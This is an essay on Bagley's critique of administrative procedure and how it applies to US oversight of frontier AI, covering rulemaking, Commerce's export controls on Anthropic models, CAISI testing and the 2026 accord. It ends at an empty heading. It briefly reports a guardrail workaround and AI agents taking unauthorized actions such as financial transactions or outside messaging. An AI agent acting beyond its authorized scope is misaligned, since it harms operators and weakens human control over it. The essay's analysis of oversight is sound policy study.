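# The procedure fetish critique of administrative law and the oversight of AI

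## How US agencies make rules, and who oversees frontier AI

Administrative law governs what government agencies may do and how they must do it. In the United States, much of it is procedure. Before an agency can bind the public with a new rule, it must usually publish its plan, hear objections, give reasons and defend those reasons in court. *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), by the law professor Nicholas Bagley, argues that lawyers expect too much of these steps, which do little to make agencies legitimate or to keep industry from controlling them, and often stop agencies from doing their work. The argument now bears on artificial intelligence (AI) because the US government is deciding whether and how to supervise the companies that build the most capable models. Readers could take it as a case against safety review of AI, since review is itself a procedure, or as a case for a few rules about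 results and an expert agency free to act fast when a company breaks them. Choosing between these readings requires knowing something about the procedures and how far federal officials follow them for AI today.

### One rule, from statute to enforcement

Suppose Congress wants the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, to tell the government when a test turns up something dangerous. An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, so the rule begins with a statute. In this example, the statute orders the Commerce Department to require reports of test results that point to a severe risk, and lets the department decide which models and tests are covered, what counts as severe, and how soon developers must report. Lawyers call this delegation, and courts accept it as long as Congress has given the agency some principle to follow.

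Commerce staff then draft the rule. Suppose it requires a report within 72 hours of any test in which a model gives real help toward making a biological weapon or enters a computer system without permission. Because the rule matters to a large industry, the draft goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, which reviews significant rules under an executive order President Clinton signed in 1993. Its staff look at costs and benefits and send the draft to other agencies, which may object. The same office must also clear the reporting form under the Paperwork Reduction Act, because the rule demands information from private parties.

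Next, Commerce publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that sets the default steps for agency rules and orders and for court review of them, requires this notice. Anyone may then send written comments, usually for 30 to 60 days. A developer might write that 72 hours is too short to confirm a result, a university might object that the definition covers harmless coursework, and a safety group might point out that the rule misses models used only inside the company. Commerce must consider the comments and answer the important points. This process is called notice and comment.

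If Commerce still wants the rule, it revises the text and sends it back to the White House for a second review. It then publishes the final rule with an explanation that is often far longer than the rule itself. The rule ordinarily takes effect at least 30 days later, and Congress can cancel it with a resolution that the president signs or that Congress passes over his veto. A contested rule often takes years to get from first draft to final text.

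A developer who dislikes the rule can sue. In judicial review, a court examines whether Commerce had the power it claimed, followed the required steps and gave sound reasons. A judge who finds a serious fault can set the rule aside, and Commerce may have to repeat much of the work. If the rule survives, Commerce can enforce it. When a developer withholds a dangerous result for a month, Commerce can investigate and seek the penalties set by the statute.

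Agencies can sometimes skip the comment period, for instance when delay would do harm or when the rule concerns foreign affairs. They may then issue an interim rule, which can bind people before anyone has commented. On November 16, 2026, Commerce issued an interim rule that addressed a loophole through which Chinese AI developers had rented computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

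### Rules, orders and guidance

The imaginary reporting rule applies to the future conduct of every developer in its scope. An order, by contrast, decides the rights or duties of a particular party. Commerce would issue an order if it told one company to hand over the results of one test, or granted or refused that company a license. Orders do not go through notice and comment, but the company can usually contest the decision before the agency and then in court.

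In June 2026 Commerce took action of this kind against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that barred the company from sharing two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, with any foreign national anywhere without a license. Officials call this an "is-informed" letter, which S&P Global describes as a formal, private notice to one company of an additional license requirement.

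*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), a CNN report, describes Fable as a version of Mythos with extra guardrails for public use. The government acted after a partner company, which CNN identified as Amazon, reported a way around those guardrails. Anthropic responded that the workaround was simple and that other public models had similar ones. The ban covered even the company's own foreign employees, and Anthropic disabled customer access to both models. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, after what Lutnick described as two weeks of work with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. Anthropic could not count on the usual route to court, because Congress exempted most of what Commerce does under the 2018 Act from the APA's procedures and judicial review provisions.

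Guidance is an agency's statement of how it reads the law or what it recommends. An agency can normally issue it without taking public comments, and it does not bind anyone by itself. Under the imaginary rule, Commerce might publish examples of results that it regards as dangerous. On October 16, 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) jointly issued a real document of a similar kind, with ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists among them strict limits on network access, ways to shut an agent down quickly, drills and outside auditors. Voluntary standards can still become influential. According to a May 2026 article in the National Law Review, buyers increasingly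 treat NIST's general framework for AI risk as a baseline in procurement and contracting.

### Why frontier models might need oversight

Part of the concern is misuse. A model that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, and Gold reported that experts think Mythos can exploit such flaws at an unprecedented pace. Anthropic at first gave the model only to key partners so that they could secure critical software. Another fear is that a model could give a would-be attacker the expertise to make or spread a pathogen.

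AI models can also cause harm without a malicious user. Developers increasingly run models as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision, and an agent may exceed the scope its operator authorized. The October practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Examples include making financial transactions or messaging outside parties without authorization. The three agencies count an action as instructed if an attacker tricked the agent with planted text, so the term covers only cases in which the agent itself departed from its task. By November 2026 the Associated Press was describing public anxiety over "mounting reports" of out-of-control agents.

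These dangers concern the state partly because developers would not bear all of the harm. Developers also run most of the tests, so they learn of problems first and can decide how much to disclose. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* contrasts AI with cars, for which federal researchers run crash tests, publish the data and set national standards. The arguments against doing the same for AI are largely about speed and competition. President Trump opened his June 2026 order on frontier models by refusing to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation".

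### Federal oversight in December 2026

No federal statute requires developers to submit frontier models for safety testing or wait for clearance before releasing them. States including California, New York and Illinois have frontier-model laws, according to Mondaq. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. Apart from export controls and laws that apply to business in general, federal oversight consists of a testing office, an executive order and an accord, and companies take part in all three voluntarily.

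The testing office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards body. The center began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal offices to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. By mid-October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

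CAISI tests models by agreement with developers, who give its staff access. The tests look for national security risks, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and threats to critical infrastructure. Early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provided for access both before and after a model's public release. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier company. CAISI cannot hold up a release or compel a developer to cooperate, but its assessments may matter to officials who can. When members of Congress pressed the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls on who had analyzed the Anthropic models, he said that another part of the department handled assessments and named CAISI.

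CAISI is small and unsettled. AP put its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A director hired in April 2026 lost the job within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and in November the head of NIST was still also serving as acting director. CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August. AP, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, reported that CAISI staff had been asked by the White House to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry, while others think that closeness to the president might bring CAISI more prominence and money.

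Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gives other agencies the leading role. In May, administration officials were debating a much stronger policy that would have required government clearance before certain models could be released. The president's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of products. An earlier draft of the order asked developers for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The final order asks for up to 30 days.

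Under the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies develop a classified set of tests for a model's cyber capabilities, and the director of the NSA sets the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Biological risk does not affect the threshold. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government can choose together. That release may come before any public launch.

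Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Section 5(c) adds that the order creates no right enforceable against the government in court. Section 3(c) limits only what officials may do under section 3, and section 5(a) preserves the powers that agencies hold under statutes. Within weeks of signing, the administration had used one of those statutes against Anthropic. It had also asked OpenAI to limit its upcoming GPT-5.6 model to a small number of government-approved partners, and OpenAI objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". In practice, both developers faced something close to pre-release approval in a month when the president had disclaimed any general power to require it.

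The Congressional Research Service noted that the voluntary design could leave gaps if large developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or 30 days proved too short to find the risks. Outsiders have had little means of checking for such gaps. The White House declared the framework final on August 3 without disclosing the document, the testing metrics or a starting date, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The text was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Because the framework binds no company, officials did not have to put it through notice and comment.

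The most recent addition is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29. Each company agrees to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and to make sure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team is to check that these controls work, as is an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee is to receive their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems they identify. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose who examines it and, to a large extent, how.

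On December 3, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories and agreed on deadlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which draws on a Reuters report. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance by then. A company that misses these dates breaks no law, but the accord, as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, says that as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

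## Bagley's argument and the replies to it

*The Procedure Fetish* (Bagley, 2019) begins by asking why Democrats oppose adding procedure to agencies' work but do not try to remove any. For some twenty years, Republicans in Congress had tried to restrain regulators by adding procedural steps. The Regulatory Accountability Act, a 2017 bill, would have required oral hearings with cross-examination for the most important rules, written White House cost-benefit review into statute, made guidance harder to issue and let courts enforce all of these duties. Republicans hoped the bill would lead agencies to regulate less, and most Democrats opposed it because they expected it to have that effect. Bagley reasons that if more procedure would keep agencies from protecting workers and cleaning up water, removing some of the existing procedure should help them do those things. Yet Democrats had no bill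 of their own, and they had not tried to streamline administrative law even in 2009 and 2010, when they controlled Congress and the White House. In a short summary on the legal blog Notice & Comment, also titled *The Procedure Fetish*, Bagley wrote that his main target was "my friends on the left".

Bagley lists many constraints on agencies that he says "could and perhaps should be reconsidered", though he argues the case in detail for only a few. In earlier work he had criticized the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) for slowing regulation without good reason. He had also argued that courts should stop presuming that they may review agency action, especially before an agency has enforced the rule in question, and that judges should not automatically throw out a decision when they find a defect in it. To these he adds the demands that courts have built onto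 notice and comment, including the "logical outgrowth" doctrine, which forces an agency to start over if its final rule departs too far from its proposal. He also includes rulings that strike down guidance as a rule in disguise, injunctions by which one judge blocks a rule nationwide, and the Information Quality Act, which industry uses to petition agencies to correct data.

He thinks liberals are reluctant because they have absorbed two beliefs about agencies. The first is that agencies stand on weak constitutional ground and need strict procedure to be legitimate, and the second is that procedure keeps small, well-organized interests from controlling them. The officials who built the New Deal agencies in the 1930s cared more about results than about procedure, and President Franklin Roosevelt vetoed a stricter forerunner of the APA in 1940, saying that "substantial justice" was a higher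 aim than technical legalism. Liberals' views changed in the 1960s and 1970s, when a generation of lawyers who admired the civil rights movement's courtroom victories began to fear that industry had captured its regulators.

Bagley uses "proceduralism" to mean all the formal legal steps that an agency must complete before it can act. He excludes steps that an agency adopts by choice, because it can drop them when they get in the way. He does not equate less procedure with no control, since Congress and the president can restrain an agency that faces no mandated procedure. He concedes that mandated procedures have benefits, and he calls choosing among them an "optimization problem" that involves trade-offs among efficiency, legal rights and public accountability. People disagree about the right balance, and there is little good evidence on how most procedures affect it. Without that evidence,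 Bagley cannot show how much procedure would be right either, and much of the article is about who should bear the burden of proof. Lawyers tend to assume that a procedure is worth having until someone proves otherwise, and Bagley wants them to start from doubt.

In 1946 the APA required an agency making a rule only to give notice of the subject, take comments and publish a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. By the 1970s judges expected agencies to disclose the evidence they relied on and answer every important comment. Congress added laws on open records, open meetings and paperwork, and President Reagan gave OIRA power to hold up major rules. From the mid-1990s Congress also required agencies to study burdens on small businesses and local governments. Bagley compares the result to what companies say about regulation, that each requirement looks reasonable alone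 but together they stop things from getting done.

### Why procedure favors inaction

Procedures take up staff time that an agency could spend on something else. Publishing a notice takes little work, but analyzing costs, answering comments and preparing for a lawsuit can occupy many people. The delay is often longer than the work requires, because senior officials oversee several projects at once and each step that needs their attention has to wait. Bagley takes this point from Herbert Simon, who studied how organizations make decisions. Agencies usually have too few people for their duties, so even a small requirement can hold up a rule.

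Delay helps a rule's opponents, who can use the time to lobby the agency, Congress and the White House, give money to important politicians and wait for an election to change the people in charge. A developer who opposed the hypothetical 72-hour reporting rule could look for allies during two White House reviews, a comment period and a lawsuit, and a new president might take office before the rule had any effect.

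Some steps also give an outsider, such as a court or OIRA, the power to stop a rule. Bagley cites research showing that about one in three court challenges to agency action succeeds on some ground. In the years he considers, about four dozen OIRA employees reviewed between 415 and 831 significant actions a year. Lisa Heinzerling, a former official at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), reported that many rules stayed at OIRA long past the deadline of 90 or 120 days. Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA under President Obama, had already defended such delays, writing that they usually mean important issues need more discussion. Bagley answers that the agency still has to wait, whether or not the discussion is worthwhile.

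Courts and OIRA also influence rules that they never reject. An agency that fears a lawsuit may choose a weaker rule, avoid the subject altogether, or spend months writing a defense that no judge will read. An agency that does nothing has less to fear from the courts or from OIRA, which mostly reviews what agencies send it and can do little to make an idle agency start work.

Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule have argued that administrative law has no ideological slant, partly because the Supreme Court required regulators in *State Farm*, a 1983 case about car safety, to justify repealing a rule as well as adopting one. Bagley disagrees because an agency can weaken regulation without repealing anything. It can decline to write a rule or stop enforcing an old one, and courts seldom intervene in either case. An agency that wants to kill a rule can also use industry's cost estimates, which Thomas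 McGarity and Ruth Ruttenberg found were usually too high, sometimes many times over. The people a rule protects rarely have the data to contest these estimates.

Doing nothing also does more harm as the world changes. New technologies, among which Bagley names AI, bring risks that existing rules do not cover, while old rules come to look outdated and easy to abandon. He concludes that procedure favors inaction and, over time, a libertarian program over a progressive one.

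The idea that procedure discourages rulemaking is easier to believe than any estimate of how much it does. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee counted federal regulations over several decades and found that agencies issued many, fairly quickly. They took this as evidence against ossification, the claim that procedure has made rulemaking so slow and costly that agencies avoid it. Bagley, drawing on the law professor Richard Pierce, responds that the claim concerns economically important rules, which a count of everyday rules can miss. He adds that agencies may be issuing many weak rules in place of a few strong ones, and that a more complicated world ought to produce more rules, so a steady number could hide a shortfall. These objections are reasonable, but the last is hard to test because nobody can observe the rules agencies would have issued under lighter procedure.

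### Legitimacy

Bagley separates two meanings of legitimacy that lawyers often run together. The legal one concerns the Constitution. Agencies make rules, enforce them and decide disputes under them, although the Constitution gives legislative, executive and judicial power to separate branches. Many lawyers think procedure partly compensates for this. Bagley thinks there is nothing to compensate for, since Congress has given agencies such powers since the beginning of the Republic and can take them back by statute. He adds that if agencies were unconstitutional, a comment period would not cure the problem. In what he calls a "sucker's game", lawyers who think agencies have something to compensate for will always find a reason for one more procedure, because anything that slows an agency will seem to make it a little more constitutional.

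The other meaning is sociological and concerns whether people respect an agency and accept its authority. Bagley thinks this depends mostly on whether an agency seems capable, informed, prompt, responsive and fair. Mandated steps can help, but an agency may lose respect if they delay its actions for years. His main example is the Federal Reserve. It does not use notice and comment to set its main interest rate, and when he wrote, it was exempt from White House review and largely free from court review in its oversight of banks. In a 2018 Pew Research Center poll, 63 percent of Americans held a favorable view of it and 19 percent an unfavorable one.

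The Defense Department has even more power over people's lives. The APA exempts military functions from its usual steps for rules and orders, and courts stay out of decisions about where to send troops. Bagley quotes a 2016 Gallup report that confidence in the military had remained "consistently high" while faith in many other institutions had fallen. He also points to the Internal Revenue Service, which long ignored many of the procedures that other agencies follow. Most Americans paid their taxes anyway, even when they were unlikely to be caught if they didn't. His last example is the police, who work under far fewer administrative rules than most agencies. In 2017, 57 percent of Americans told Gallup they had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in them.

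These examples refute the claim that an agency needs the APA's procedures to win public trust, but they do not show that the EPA would keep its standing if Congress took those procedures away. Bagley himself says that popularity is related to legitimacy but not the same thing, and the polls are from 2016 to 2018. The Federal Reserve also has other constraints, since a committee votes on interest rates and publishes its decisions, and the chair testifies before Congress. People may admire soldiers for reasons unrelated to how the Defense Department makes decisions. The police example is the weakest, since Bagley acknowledges that police departments face challenges to their legitimacy in minority communities. Procedure exists partly for the people who have the most reason to fear an agency's power, and a national average is a poor measure of their trust.

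His argument about companies is stronger. A person who loses a benefits claim may accept the result more readily after a fair hearing, but Bagley expects a corporation to weigh the cost of complying against the likely penalties and damage to its reputation. On that view, an agency that answered an AI developer's comments at length would not get better compliance with its reporting rule by doing so.

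Procedure can also damage an agency's reputation. Judges publicly criticize agencies for mistakes, and newspapers report agencies' losses in court more often than their victories. The Freedom of Information Act, which entitles anyone to request federal records, gives agencies more work than they can handle, and their late replies make them look even less competent. Bagley describes how years of litigation over a Clean Water Act rule left different states under different law.

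Bagley relies most on history. After half a century of added procedure, the opponents of federal agencies distrust them as much as before, which he takes as proof that they really object to state power. This is good evidence that procedure will not win those opponents over, but weaker evidence about the rest of the public, because nobody knows how much other people would have trusted agencies with fewer safeguards.

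### Capture

The second defense of procedure is that it prevents capture, in which a small, organized group gets an agency to serve it at the expense of the wider public. Bagley accepts that this happens but thinks the word is an exaggeration. Most agencies pay some attention to the industry they regulate without being wholly under its control. It is also hard to say when influence has become excessive, because a committed minority should sometimes prevail over a majority that hardly cares. Calling an agency captured therefore requires some idea of how much influence each side should have had.

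Bagley thinks procedures often fail to prevent capture because they usually give everyone the same right to take part. Using that right takes money, staff and technical knowledge. A company with a large stake in a rule will pay for lawyers and experts, while each member of the public has too little at stake to do the same. Adding another opportunity to participate may therefore help the company most. Studies of rulemaking have found that businesses submit far more comments than public interest groups do, which supports Bagley's account of who participates.

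The same thing happens with open records. Margaret Kwoka, a law professor, found that businesses use the Freedom of Information Act the most, to learn about competitors, resell government data or advise investors. Reporters and watchdog groups, for whom Congress mainly intended the law, make fewer requests and wait longer because of the business requests.

Bagley then turns to hard-look review, in which judges closely examine whether an agency considered the right factors and explained its choice. Lawyers often defend it as a check on capture. He argues that this check works only if a captured agency acts in ways that courts can review, and often it will do nothing. The public's defenders would also have to sue often enough to matter, and judges would have to strike down the captured actions rather than the sound ones. He doubts this last condition too, because an industry strong enough to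 influence an agency can also help it write a persuasive technical defense. Judges will sometimes strike down good rules, and the harm from those mistakes has to be weighed against the benefit of catching captured ones. Finally, the pressure may come from Congress or the White House, and reviewing the agency's reasoning does not address that pressure.

To see who sues, Bagley collected the reported 2015 and 2016 cases challenging agency rules in the two federal courts in Washington, D.C. Regulated companies or their trade associations brought 66 of the 106 cases, and public interest groups took part in 30. These figures, which he calls rough, suggest that industry's advantage is smaller in court than in the comment process, though they don't cover who won. They also show that the public could lose out if Congress cut back judicial review, since public interest groups took part in more than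 a quarter of the cases.

Bagley objects mainly to procedures that private parties can easily set in motion and that heavily burden an agency. He does not conclude that procedure must always favor the rich, and he does not object to participation or openness as such. He mentions proposals by the law professor Wendy Wagner to subsidize public interest groups and limit how much material anyone can submit, and cites another law professor, David Pozen, who proposes that agencies publish information without waiting for a request. These proposals would all require agencies to follow new rules.

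### The conclusion and its later readers

In the article's brief final part, Bagley repeats that the links between procedure, legitimacy and capture vary from case to case, and asks lawyers to study what particular procedures do at particular agencies. Until they know more, he writes, "minimalism should be the watchword," and they should be suspicious of new procedures and look for old ones to cut back. He also wants to revive the older standard of judging agencies by whether they reduce risks to health and livelihoods, protect the public from private corporations and distribute wealth and power more fairly. He offers no test for deciding which procedures should survive, so a reader who accepts his argument up to this point could still disagree with him about nearly any item on his list.

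In 2019 Bagley described critics of procedure as marginal in academic debate and absent from politics, but that has changed. In an essay for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, the political scientists Thomas Burke and Jeb Barnes report that his argument has been embraced by abundance liberals, who want government to build and deliver more. These include writers such as the journalist Ezra Klein and Jennifer Pahlka, a former White House technology official. Feinstein and Walters (2026), in *Valuing Administrative Democracy*, describe the abundance movement as "ascendant".

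Burke and Barnes agree that procedure is a heavy burden, but they doubt that reformers can simply remove it. They retell a case studied by the political scientist Robert Kagan. In the 1970s the Port of Oakland began planning to deepen its harbor for larger ships, and Congress authorized the project in 1986. The first plan was to dump some of the dredged mud in San Francisco Bay. After objections, the port proposed a site off the coast, then another, then a river delta inland, and opponents sued over each new plan. In 1992 the port got permission for a plan that put some of the mud in the bay after all, and the work ended in 1995. No proceeding in those years found the proposed plans environmentally dangerous.

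In Burke and Barnes's view, the underlying problem was that no official or agency was trusted enough to settle the matter. Courts took on that role because Americans on the left and right distrust concentrated authority. On this account, Bagley is right about the drawbacks of procedure but too quick to blame lawyers for the demand for it. Reformers who remove a lawsuit would still have to create a decision-maker whom people will accept.

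### What the replies add

Kathryn Kovacs supports Bagley in *Progressive Textualism in Administrative Law* (2019), the response in the Michigan Law Review's online edition, and offers a legal route to his goal. She argues that liberals should read the APA closely, because its text imposes only modest duties. Courts have added others, including a full record of the rulemaking, notice of the information behind a proposal, disclosure of private contacts and a long explanation of the final rule. In her view, these additions contradict the statute's text and history, so judges could drop them without Congress.

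Applying the APA's text faithfully could also bring some procedure back. Kovacs acknowledges that the text may require trial-type hearings for more rules than the Supreme Court has held, which might slow some agencies down. She replies that a ruling requiring those hearings might push Congress to act. Relying on that is risky, since by her own account Congress has not meaningfully amended the APA in decades. Her response strengthens Bagley's claim that judges created much of the procedure, but it does not show that the original statute struck the right balance for agencies today.

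Jeffrey Pojanowski's review for Jotwell, an online journal in which law professors recommend new scholarship, is also largely approving. He says the article will change how he teaches the subject. He is more open than Bagley to proposals that would require Congress to approve major rules. He also predicts disagreement from some opponents of big government, who may like procedure for the same reason Bagley dislikes it, which is that it slows agencies down. If they think agencies have too much power but cannot abolish them, they may settle for slowing them.

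Bagley's argument about inaction has little force for conservatives who dislike regulation. He says that no level of procedure is neutral and that the Republican bills reflect political priorities, and he does not call those priorities bad. His case for speed depends on wanting agencies to do more. His argument about capture applies more widely, because these conservatives may also dislike rules that favor the companies with the best lawyers.

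Nielson (2018) offers a more direct challenge in *Sticky Regulations*, arguing that slow procedure can make an agency more effective. Suppose a regulator wants companies to make an expensive investment that will pay off over ten years. If the next administration could cancel the rule in a week, a cautious company would wait. If changing the rule is slow and difficult, the company can expect it to last long enough to recover its money. Nielson argues that lawyers who treat delay as pure loss overlook this benefit, but does not claim that every procedure does more good than harm.

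Bagley answers in a footnote that the benefit arises only under strict conditions. The agency must offer companies more than one way to comply, and the option it prefers must require a large investment up front. Even then, he says, an agency that cared enough about the investment could have required it. This narrows the argument, but companies also have to invest to meet binding rules. An AI developer deciding whether to build a secure laboratory for testing biological risks might do the minimum and wait unless it had some assurance that the requirement would outlast the current administration.

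Mandated procedure provides this assurance poorly. In *A Comment on Aaron Nielson's Latest "Sticky Regulations" Article*, May discusses how Nielson applies the idea to net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. The Federal Communications Commission adopted strong net neutrality rules in 2015 and repealed them in 2017, each time after notice and comment. Congress can give companies firmer assurance by writing a duty into statute or setting a minimum period before an agency may change a rule.

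In a second article, *Optimal Ossification*, Nielson adds that delay gives the public time to respond to the most significant rules and that people can lose confidence in law that changes too fast. Together, his points justify some delay before an agency reverses a rule that people rely on. They do less to justify the years an agency may take to issue its first rule on a new danger, since nobody has yet invested in reliance on that rule.

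Defenders of participation and reason-giving think that unelected officials owe people a hearing and an explanation. Bagley does not deny this. He replies that agencies can listen through stakeholder meetings, designated public representatives or negotiated rulemaking, and that a duty to explain does not settle how long the explanation should be or how strictly a judge should examine it. This is a good answer to anyone who defends every detail of notice and comment on democratic grounds.

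But when Bagley denies that agencies are less democratic than Congress, he relies partly on a legal requirement to give reasons. He draws on the work of Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, who holds that agencies gain democratic standing from having to explain their decisions in terms of widely shared goals. If Mashaw is right, at least one legal obligation does contribute to legitimacy, and Congress would weaken Bagley's case for trusting agencies by abolishing it.

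Feinstein (2024), in *Legitimizing Agencies*, ran experiments to test which features make agencies seem legitimate to Americans. Expert decision-makers insulated from politics made agencies seem more legitimate. There was some evidence that public participation did too, but none that greater presidential control did. The finding on expertise fits Bagley's view that people respect competent agencies. Given the finding on participation, he should not dismiss it as a concern of lawyers alone.

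However, an experiment draws attention to features that people may never notice in daily life, and Bagley thinks the public knows almost nothing about administrative procedure. Feinstein and Walters observe that both supporters and critics of participation have relied on assumptions about how much the public values it. The defenders' objection holds for a real chance to be heard and a public explanation, but it does not justify the particular steps that courts and Congress have added to them.

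The remaining objection is about who controls the agencies. During Trump's first term, courts repeatedly blocked agencies from suspending Obama-era rules without following the required steps, and liberals valued procedure as a means of resistance. Bagley anticipated this objection, and his broad reply is that "President Trump is temporary; administrative law is not." He also admits that procedure can protect what Democrats have achieved, but argues that it protects too little. The same administration could still cut enforcement, and EPA actions against polluters fell sharply. Courts could not stop the agency from reassigning environmental crime investigators to guard its administrator.

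That reply is weaker now that Trump is president again, and lawyers who design administrative law have to expect presidents they distrust. Bagley's account of bias toward inaction deals well with an administration that wants to do less, since neglect needs little procedure. But it leaves out that a conservative president may also want to use power against a company, a university or a group of immigrants, and then the steps that delay a clean water rule delay him too. Burke and Barnes note that the Supreme Court has become less deferential to agencies, and that liberals might take comfort from this if the justices applied it consistently to Trump.

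Bagley's other safeguards are Congress and the president, and when the president is the source of the problem, only Congress is left. Commerce's June 2026 letter to Anthropic is a recent example of an agency acting with few legal checks, since the APA hardly constrained it. The government may have had good reason to act quickly, but anyone who would give an agency the same freedom over all frontier models has to explain what would stop officials from using it for worse reasons.

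## Duties on agencies and duties on companies

A reader persuaded by Bagley might turn his argument against AI safety review, meaning any required examination of a frontier model or its developer for severe risks. The case would run:

1. Procedure blocks useful action.
2. Safety review is procedure.
3. Therefore, safety review blocks useful action.

The conclusion follows only if "procedure" means the same thing in both premises. The first premise uses Bagley's meaning, the "formal legal obstacles that an agency must negotiate" to get something done, while the second uses the everyday meaning, any required series of steps. Safety review is a procedure in the everyday sense, but most of its steps bind a company rather than an agency. The developer has to hand over a model, answer the testers' questions or fix a fault.

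The argument fails even if it uses one meaning throughout. On Bagley's meaning, the second premise is false of any duty that falls on a developer. On the everyday meaning, the first premise becomes the claim that required steps block useful action no matter who has to take them, which Bagley does not defend. His evidence concerns the White House's small reviewing staff, agencies' fear of lawsuits and industry's dominance of comment periods. It does not show that testing requirements keep companies from doing useful things.

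Some of Bagley's reasoning carries over to companies, which, like agencies, have too few people for their projects and must wait on busy managers. But whether a delay is bad depends on what it holds up. Delaying a clean water rule leaves people without its protection, while delaying a model to test it withholds the model's benefits but also spares people its dangers. Bagley objects to slowing a state that is trying to protect the public, and he has no general objection to slowing people down.

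Bagley compares procedure with business regulation only to complain that politicians care about the burden on companies and not the burden on agencies. President Obama told agencies to look for excessively burdensome rules, and in 2017 President Trump ordered them to withdraw two old rules for each new one. No president made a similar effort to relieve the agencies. Bagley wants the burden on agencies to get the same attention, and his comparison leaves open how heavy the burden on companies should be.

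One can classify a requirement by asking who cannot act until someone completes it. Under the imaginary 72-hour reporting rule, the comment period binds the Commerce Department and the report binds the developer. An agency usually has to complete its own steps before it can impose any on a company. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, makes this point about regulators with powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Congress would set general principles and leave the technical details to the agency, which would have to go through notice and comment and face review in court. Anyone who wants safety review soon therefore has a reason to share Bagley's dislike of procedure.

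### What Bagley and later writers say about AI

Bagley's 2019 article mentions AI once, in a list of technologies that he says barely existed two decades earlier, along with drones, social media and driverless cars. He writes that "we only dimly understand" how to handle their risks to health, welfare and privacy, and that a state biased toward inaction will respond to new risks too slowly. He was not thinking of models that could help someone make a pathogen, but he presents AI as a reason for the state to do more, which makes him an awkward authority to cite for leaving developers alone. He does not seem to have applied the argument to AI since.

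The closest recent work is Caputo's *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026). He describes a "capability-accountability trap" that dates back to 1887. New technology forces government to become more sophisticated, which makes agencies harder for the generalists in courts and Congress to understand. The law has responded by reviewing agencies' procedure instead of the substance of their decisions. Caputo thinks the resulting layers of requirements have ossified agencies without giving the public real control over them. He interprets the Supreme Court's recent rulings against agencies as an attempt to shrink government to a size that outsiders can understand. Those rulings include *Loper Bright* (2024), which ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Caputo agrees with Bagley about how procedure has affected the state.

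*America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also supports Bagley's worry about inaction. It argues that safety questions get harder as models improve, so each delay in building the government's capacity does more harm than the last. But it also warns that each improvised intervention sets a precedent, which can lead toward a predictable process or make the next intervention more arbitrary. Bagley pays less attention to the danger of increasingly arbitrary intervention.

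*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, takes the other side. It argues that however fast technology moves, "the law must not chase it," and opposes statutes and regulations written for particular technological threats, partly because of capture. Someone who accepts this argument would welcome the slowness that Bagley deplores. The two sides could agree on how long rulemaking takes and still differ over whether the state should regulate new technology at all.

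### When a slow agency blocks the company

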